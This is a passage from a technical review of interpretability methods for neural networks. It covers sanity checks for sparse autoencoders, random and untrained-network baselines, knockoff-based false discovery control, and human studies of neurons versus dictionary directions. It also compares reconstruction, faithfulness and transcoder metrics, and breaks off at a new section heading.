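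The choice of null model also matters. Comparing the trained dictionary with one made of random directions tests whether training the dictionary made a difference, and comparing it with a dictionary trained on a random network tests whether training the network did.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the correct L0.

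When all the concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 concept directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions, so the activations contained enough information to recover them. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them belonging to the most common concepts. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions, even when its L0 is right.

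Nobody knows the right directions in a language model. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that had random parts:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only each feature's threshold and the direction it adds.

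Each SAE had 73,728 features and trained on 500 million tokens. The probing score below measures how well the single most predictive feature detects a labelled concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from swapping feature values between words. If the experimenter replaces some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

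| BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To score interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 features from up to 15 passages. Another copy of the model then used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

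Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, which slightly overstates how well the random versions do. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run. The main comparison also uses whichever random version did best on each score, and no single version did well on all of them. Still, random directions reached a probing score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that the directions are right. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept, even if their directions are random.

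The soft-frozen features are also less random than their name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a good deal about a concept. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because when the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

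Another reason is that the encoder learns freely in both frozen-decoder versions. The encoder determines which passages activate a feature, and the interpretability score depends only on those passages. A feature can therefore have a good description even if its direction is random. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The interpretability score seems to detect whether the encoder has learned something, but it can't confirm that a feature's direction is meaningful.

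In the other two layers, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on editing, and the random versions scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail to change any target fact but preserve all the others. Neither kind of SAE edited well in those layers, so these scores are little help in judging whether the trained directions are better than random ones.

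Explained variance best separated trained SAEs from those with fully frozen parts, though it had failed to reveal the wrong directions in the artificial data. Probing with five features instead of one also helped separate them. In the layer shown in the table, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best random version 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three random versions alongside any new type of SAE and looking at the gap on each score separately.

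### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A dictionary can also describe its data accurately without revealing anything the network has learned. To test for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A third used the models' actual weights from before training.

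They also ran a control in which the test should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance and the similarity between original and rebuilt activations also often failed to separate trained from random networks. The interpretability scores separated them better in small models, where random networks scored lower. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

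This is probably because text contains readable patterns before any network processes it. A random network still gives a word such as "bank" similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for "bank", and the description "the word bank" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues mention that SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones when the data were chess games. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily appear as sparse patterns in the input the way words do.

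A simple measure of variety did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples, then turned these totals into shares p. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ p log p.

A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

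High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, because the control had consistently high entropy too. A feature that responds to many unrelated tokens would look abstract by this measure. Entropy is therefore useful only together with an interpretability score, which the control failed. A feature with low entropy may still be learned, since a trained network may well have a feature for a single word.

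The researchers couldn't compare the networks by how well the sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserved their predictions, because a random network predicts badly with or without one. Tests of behaviour are therefore harder to pass by only describing the input.

### Repeating the training

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in the table from three seeds. The explained variance of the fully trained version varied by only about 0.001, but this doesn't show that the three dictionaries contained the same features. They list sensitivity to starting values among the known weaknesses of SAEs, citing a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

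In one experiment, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and at that early point its directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting points. If an SAE can get most of its score by adjusting the directions it starts with, that would be one reason why different starting directions often lead to different features.

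To measure agreement, a researcher can pair each feature in one dictionary with the most similar unpaired feature in the other, then count the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Chance agreement is rarely a problem in a large model. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. In the artificial data, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.34, so the threshold must be chosen more carefully for small layers. Researchers should also check that paired features are active on the same inputs, because features can have similar directions but different activation thresholds.

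Agreement between runs mainly shows that a feature doesn't depend on a particular set of random starting values. A feature that appears in only one run may still match a concept the model uses, because if the model has more concepts than the dictionary has features, each run may pick up a different selection of the rare ones. Errors can also recur in every run. Feature absorption reduces the training loss, so every run may produce a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short". The feature for "bank" in a random network would probably recur too.

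### Controlling false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for features related to a concept can also produce matches by chance. If none of 512 features is related to sentiment, and a researcher accepts any feature whose correlation with sentiment would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, about 26 features will pass.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another, and with the other original features, as the originals do. But they contain no information about the labels beyond what the originals contain. A classifier receives the originals and the copies and gives each one a weight. For a feature with weight β and a copy with weight β′, the statistic is

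W = |β| − |β′|.

If the feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept on average.

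Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features and set q to 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the second conclusion doesn't follow. A feature for place names could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. The classifier also penalizes weights, so if two features carry the same information, it may give nearly all the weight to one and leave the other below the threshold.

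The method limits the average share of false discoveries over many uses, so more than 13 of these 129 features could still be false. Even the limit on the average is approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The knockoffs are also random, so repeating the procedure with new ones would show which features pass consistently.

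A feature that passes may carry information that the model doesn't use, just as a probe can detect such information. Knockoffs are most useful for narrowing a long list of features before running tests that need more compute, such as ablation. The same procedure would work for neuron groups if the researcher used each group's average activation in place of a feature's activation.

### Null models for neuron groups

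Neuron groups need different null models, because their directions come from real neurons and the doubtful part is which neurons belong together.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neurons between groups in the same layer | The neurons, group sizes and layers | Whether the combination matters |
| Draw random neurons from the same layers | Group sizes and layers | Whether the members differ from ordinary neurons |
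| Shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs, then cluster again | Each neuron's range of activations | Whether the neurons are co-active more than chance predicts |

A group can outperform random neurons but not swapped ones if its members are each influential but have no particular connection to each other. Shilov and colleagues used shuffled groups of the swapped kind, which are a demanding comparison. As with functional networks, the randomly drawn neurons should be about as active as the real members.

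An untrained network is a useful null model for groups as well, because similar-looking pictures can produce groups without any training.

A second clustering run shows how stable the groups are. Many algorithms process the neurons in a random order, so a new seed can change the result even on the same data. Using a different half of the data is a harder test because it also changes the estimated links. Suppose a group has six neurons in the first run and its closest match in the second has five, with four in common. Their Jaccard similarity is 4/7, or about 0.57. Two random groups of these sizes from the 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would almost never share even one neuron, so even a weak match would exceed chance.

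Checking whether a group's important members return is more informative than counting how many return. If the second run lost the layer 14 neuron from the group for "an", the group would keep five of its six neurons but lose the most effective one. A stable group can still mix concepts, since the same cluster of car and road neurons may return in every run.

### Human tests of neurons and directions

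People can check whether a unit's examples have something recognisable in common, as long as the task has wrong answers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, the earlier study of AlexNet, used shuffled pictures as a null model. Each of 22 participants saw two versions of a series of pictures that ran along a neuron or a principal component, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

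The study also measured how many principal components or neurons it takes to describe a layer. In the first fully connected layer, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Principal components capture the most variance by definition, so neurons could not have done better. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. This is better evidence that the components matter to the network's performance, but each may still mix several concepts.

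In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of neurons with dictionary directions. They recruited 481 people online, and 392 successfully completed one of three experiments. Each participant saw either only neurons or only dictionary directions, and answered 40 questions after a practice session.

In each question, nine images on the right strongly activated a unit and nine on the left activated it weakly. The participant had to decide which of two new images belonged with those on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with ten different questions per unit.

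The researchers found a flaw in the first experiment and in earlier versions of this task. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly by choosing the image without a monkey, even if they haven't worked out what the unit responds to. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

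| Experiment | Neurons: correct answers | Dictionary directions: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The margins of error were about 1.5 percentage points, and the dictionary directions were significantly better each time. The differences are larger than they look, because guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of the questions about ResNet50's neurons in the second experiment, and in about 70% of those about dictionary directions. Matching the categories nearly doubled the gap for ResNet50. Colin and colleagues looked through the questions and think the matching only partly solved the problem.

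Colin and colleagues found that accuracy for dictionary directions rose with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows in deeper layers.

This is plausible, since concepts in later layers tend to be more specific, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. With about 80 units of each kind, the two correlations differ by roughly 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1 in VGG16, if the units are treated as independent. Depth also accounts for only 12–14% of the variation in accuracy across dictionary directions.

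The way the researchers chose the directions also limits what the results show about dictionaries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This allows a fair one-to-one comparison and shows whether separating the patterns behind a mixed neuron makes its images easier to understand, which matters for grouping. But it doesn't test a sparse autoencoder or, as the researchers acknowledge, a dictionary for a whole layer. Giving participants directions learned from an untrained network would show how much of the improvement comes from sorting similar images together.

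The directions seemed to influence the classifiers' decisions. Using activation times gradient, the researchers estimated that the directions were about as influential as the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more influential in VGG16.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely the directions aligned with single neurons. For a direction d in a layer with p neurons, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

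where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of its entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. It is 1 if the direction involves a single neuron and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) scores about 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were more spread out. This may be a sign of more superposition, but the two rotated concepts in the first section are spread over neurons without it.

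Participants did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference between the networks with neurons. Comparing networks by their neurons alone could therefore miss a difference in how easy their concepts are to recognise.

### What readable features leave unproved

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, found a much larger gap in SimLM, a search model that turns each passage and query into 768 numbers and ranks passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The researchers trained SAEs on these numbers, then gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly, along with one random passage that didn't activate it. GPT-4.1 mini identified the random passage 86% of the time for SAE features and 46% of the time for SimLM's own 768 dimensions, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

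This is good evidence for using a dictionary on such a model, but weak evidence against MLP neurons. SimLM compares its lists by cosine similarity, which stays the same if the whole space is rotated, so it gives single dimensions no special status, unlike the nonlinearity in an MLP block. Also testing random directions would show whether SimLM's dimensions are any better than arbitrary ones.

The same study shows that the most readable dictionary isn't always the most useful. Park, Kim and Ko trained SAEs with different numbers of active features, then replaced the model's original lists with the SAEs' reconstructions and ran searches. The search score below averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, counting only the first ten results. The original model scored 0.411.

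| Average number of active features | Intruders identified | Search score with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86% | 0.328 |
| 48 | 83% | 0.338 |
| 64 | 81% | 0.347 |
| 128 | 76% | 0.371 |

Across four versions of one kind of SAE, increasing the number of active features made the features harder to interpret but improved the searches. The SAE with the highest interpretability score lost the most information about the ranking. The pattern may differ for other kinds of SAE, but it shows why interpretability scores can't replace a test of the intended use.

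A description of the passages that activate a feature doesn't show how adding the feature's direction to the model's activations would change the output. In the frozen-decoder SAEs, for example, a feature might be active on passages about kindness while its direction is random, so there would be no reason to expect that adding the direction would make the output kinder. Anyone who wants to steer a model therefore has to test the direction itself.

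Asking people to predict what a model will do is one direct test of usefulness. Park, Kim and Ko gave six graduate students a query, two passages and descriptions of the active features, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. The students were right more than 90% of the time. However, no comparison group saw only the query and the passages, and people can often guess a ranking by judging which passage answers the query better. The students were also right in 92% of the cases where SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage above the correct one. These cases are the most convincing, because judging by relevance would usually give the wrong answer.

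## Comparing reconstruction, faithfulness and coverage

Features that are easy to interpret can still explain a model's behavior poorly, as seen in SimLM's search scores. Researchers usually evaluate dictionaries by their reconstruction error first, but this can also be misleading.

### Why a good reconstruction can be unfaithful

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) counts all variation equally, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular direction, and the model's next-token prediction depends only on the second. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction has an FVU of 0.01 but loses the information the prediction needs, while one that reconstructs only the second has an FVU of 0.99 and leaves the prediction intact.

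Real models can come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the residual stream, at a few positions in the text. Because of these values, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so

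FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU_rest,

where w is the direction's share of the variance and FVU_rest is the share of all other variation that the SAE misses. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w was about 0.0011 and the SAE missed 33% of the other variation. Its FVU was therefore about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.0004, and by the usual score it explained 99.96% of the variance. Across the models, standard SAEs missed 12–33% of the variation outside the main direction.

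Some of what the earlier SAEs missed affected the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan subtracted the main direction before training new SAEs, then added it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active features, the new SAEs damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less.

The same direction can distort ablation tests. An SAE might build the activation (2, 0) from two features that contribute (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose second entries cancel. Ablating one feature leaves the other's second entry uncancelled, which adds a signal that was never in the activation. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main direction, which did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. A large ablation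 effect can therefore come from how an SAE happened to divide one direction. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B. It measures how often the separate effects of several features predict the wrong direction for their joint effect on the output. A higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) wasn't associated with more of these errors. The correlation was −0.11 for subject-verb agreement and between −0.08 and −0.01 for two other tasks.

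### Putting the reconstruction into the model

A more direct test replaces the original activation with the reconstruction and measures the model's loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually came next. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives a common way to express the result:

Recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

If the loss is 2.0 in the intact model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the activation set to zero, the score is 1 − 0.4/8, or 0.95. The score is close to its maximum of 1 because setting the whole activation to zero raises the loss so much. But a rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a third less probability than the intact model does.

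The *ScopeSAE* dictionary scored 1.03 with 64 active features, which means the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. The reconstruction might be useful, but it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. KL divergence from the original predictions is a better test of faithfulness because it rises whenever the predictions change, even if they improve.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

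These tests replace a whole activation. To explain one behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units in different layers, with the connections between them, that produces it. Arora and colleagues score circuits on two measures, both of which start from a number m for the strength of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The two measures are

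faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

Here m_full comes from the intact model, m_none from the model with every candidate unit ablated, m_circuit from the model with all candidates outside the circuit ablated, and m_rest from the model with only the circuit ablated. Ablation here means setting a unit to its average over a dataset. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should produce the behaviour.

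Suppose m is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit and 1.7 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.6/3.8, or 0.95, and completeness is 1.5/3.8, or 0.39. The circuit can produce nearly all of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can still produce 39% of it. The same pattern would appear if a researcher took as the circuit only the two most effective of the six neurons that promote vowels after "an". Those two are nearly sufficient, but the other four make up for much of their loss.

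Shilov and colleagues' sufficiency and necessity tests are similar, but they apply to a few layers on a single prompt. The two measures here average m over many examples, which can hide failures. If the full model's m is 4 on each of two sentences, m_none is 0, and a circuit's m is 7 on one sentence and 1 on the other, the circuit's faithfulness is still 1. The logit difference also ignores all other tokens, so a faithful circuit might give "are" a higher logit than "is" but give "banana" a higher logit than either. The KL divergence would reveal both problems.

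### The error term

The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of an activation that a dictionary misses. In the earlier example with three directions, the SAE rebuilt (1.5, 0.87) as (1.5, 0), so the error term, (0, 0.87), contained the only sign that a second concept was present.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that SAE error terms have a lot of structure, so researchers can't ignore them as they could random noise. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a linear map that predicts the error term from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15–72% of the variation in the error. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

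The part of the reconstruction error that a linear map can predict shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries hadn't learned. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size at a given L0, so widening the dictionary may never remove it. A new SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on this remainder had worse reconstruction and less interpretable features than one trained on the predictable part. Each part of the error, including the remainder, raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

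The contents of the error also depend on the text. Dorrell worked out which patterns an ideal dictionary can leave in its error, then looked for violations in SAEs trained on web text. The clearest violations appeared in computer code and involved features that represent formatting in web text and respond to whitespace in code. The dictionary failed to capture structure in the code that it could have used.

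Researchers who edit features often add the error term back, so that they don't confuse the effect of the edit with the damage from a poor reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the general formula, which for a single feature is

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d.

To switch off a feature with a strength of 2, the experimenter subtracts 2d from the original activation, where d is the feature's direction, and leaves the rest unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies this to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one case, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

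This is good evidence that the nine features matter. But the model still had the error term, so the result doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the dictionary could support by itself.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Neurons have no error term because they are the model's own activations. But earlier studies needed far more neurons than SAE features to build an equally faithful circuit. Arora and colleagues traced this gap to two choices that had little to do with the neurons.

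One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be a verb that agrees with "athlete", such as "does". For each of four sentence patterns, it used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number to estimate each unit's influence. It then kept the most influential units, ablated the others, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

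Arora and colleagues first had to choose what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP blocks, as Liu and colleagues did for their functional networks. Arora and colleagues used hidden-layer activations instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which gives individual hidden neurons a special status that individual outputs lack.

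The second choice was how to estimate influence. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between a unit's activation on one sentence and its activation on the other. It is noisy in deep models and needed ten backward passes here. Its replacement, RelP, needs only one because it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number for the current input, which makes the backward calculation linear.

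A SwiGLU neuron also multiplies two signals, so multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results would count the neuron's influence twice. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but this method gives 3 × 4 plus 4 × 3, or 24. RelP halves both terms, which brings the total back to 12.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits. The same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two. RelP only slightly improved circuits built from MLP-output SAE features. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with SAE features, and wider SAEs didn't make the circuits much smaller.

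The comparison gave the SAEs an advantage, because an error term that was influential enough could be included in a circuit as a single unit, along with everything the dictionary had missed. A tie despite this advantage is therefore evidence in favour of the neurons.

The figure of 200 applies to a narrow behaviour, though. The sentences followed fixed patterns, and m measured only the preference between two verb forms. For ordinary text, the dense models that inneratom-ai tested needed at least 14,000 neurons per token.

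### Transcoders and pruned neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons against transcoders, the sparse dictionaries that imitate an MLP block, on ordinary text. They pruned each block by keeping only its most strongly active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128, and counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. This makes the block resemble a sparse dictionary whose fixed directions need no additional training.

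Pruning alone worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. The probable cause is that this model rescales each block's output, so removing most of the neurons changes the scale of what remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear correction for each layer,

ŷ = Wy + b,

where y is the output of the pruned block. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, and the same happened in other models. The transcoders still had a much lower FVU.

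The correction receives only the pruned output, so it can rescale and mix what the kept neurons provide but can't recover information that only the discarded neurons carried. The few kept neurons must therefore carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions. Adding further terms to the correction improved the FVU but not the KL divergence, so some of the variation that transcoders reproduce seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

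However, some of the neurons' advantage could come from a difference in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, but they describe no such training for the transcoders. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much of the advantage comes from that training.

Comparing their own transcoders avoids this problem. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained two transcoders with 32 active features, one starting from random directions and the other from neuron directions. Starting from neurons made the FVU slightly worse, at 0.209 instead of 0.195, but improved the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16.

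### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features were near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. In a space with this many dimensions, such matches are far too close to be due to chance.

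Researchers examined 13 published transcoders. In the transcoders with the fewest active features for four sizes of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 12–27% of feature activations in the first half of the layers and 43–55% in the second half. But in the smallest Qwen 3 model, their share fell from 26% in the first half to 14% in the second. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they made up a much smaller share of the dictionary in the Gemma transcoders, 7% in the later layers of the 4-billion-parameter model.

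Neuron features were also far more likely to recur when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different random seed. The table gives results for TopK transcoders with 64 active features in one late layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
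| 256,000 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately, so even the largest dictionary had about as many recurring features as the layer has units.

But this depends on the type of transcoder. Of the 262,000 features in a JumpReLU transcoder, about 13,000 matched a neuron and 67,000 recurred, so at least 54,000 recurring features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski haven't established what these features represent.

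Training may explain some of the difference. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of neuron features had moved almost completely away from their random starting directions, while those of other features typically kept a cosine similarity of about 0.48 with theirs. Features that stay near their starting directions will seldom match across runs, because each run starts from different ones. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved a long way. The TopK features could therefore be unstable because of a weakness in training, not because there are no further concepts to find.

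The researchers also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original block, which describe how each responds to small changes in its input, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was just as high with neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. For small changes, neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the block. This test doesn't cover larger interventions, such as switching off a concept.

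### Common concepts and rare phrases

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a labelled concept. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 such tasks, on subjects including sentiment, code and toxicity, and found that SAE features did no better than ordinary classifiers trained on the activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that in some of these comparisons, SAEs seemed to have an advantage until they were compared with a stronger classifier that could learn which parts of the text to use.

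Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same tasks to compare neurons with dictionary features across nine model-dictionary pairs. Neurons had the higher average score in every pair, however many units the classifier could use. With one unit in Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder features. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, features scored higher on 18, and the two tied on 25.

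The features did best on bigrams, which are pairs of words such as "public health". The researchers therefore tested 1,500 of these phrases in the first six layers. Half the examples for each phrase contained it, and the rest contained only one of its words or both words apart. The researchers then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best single unit contained the phrase.

| Test on Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | Transcoder features |
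|---|---|---|
| AUC in the first layer, one unit | 0.891 | 0.988 |
| AUC in the first layer, eight units | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Strongest example contains the phrase | 0.0% | 75.6% |

A neuron can detect a phrase well in the probe even if it doesn't represent the phrase, because the phrase is much more common in the probe's examples than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active every time "public health" occurs and on 10% of the contrasting examples, which gives it an AUC of 0.95. If, in ordinary text, the phrase ends on one token in 100,000 and the neuron is active on one in 100, only one in 1,000 of its activations occurs on the phrase, so its strongest example will almost certainly be about something else.

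A dictionary can cover rare, specific concepts that no single neuron isolates. A model with about 10,000 neurons per layer can't give each common phrase its own neuron, while a dictionary with 262,000 features has room for many of them. The model can still represent a phrase by combining neurons, as it does with three neurons for "social security".

The 75.6% comes from one published transcoder, and other dictionaries did much worse. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder with nested dictionaries and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, even though the two had similar AUCs. Neurons do better when there are more of them. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 neurons in each layer's routed experts, the best neuron's strongest example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

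It is also unclear whether the model processes each phrase as a unit. Common phrases are patterns in the text, and a dictionary can learn such patterns even from an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues found with single words. To check, a researcher could ablate the "public health" feature while keeping the error term, and test whether this changes the model's predictions after the phrase in a way that ablating features for "public" or "health" doesn't.

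Neuron features are usually least common in the first layers, where the phrase features appeared. These layers combine tokens into words and phrases, so they have to distinguish many rare inputs. In later layers, more of the active features are near-copies of neurons, and a dictionary adds less. For example, when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the activation space as the arithmetic neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, most of those they found matched single neurons.

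### Sort tests

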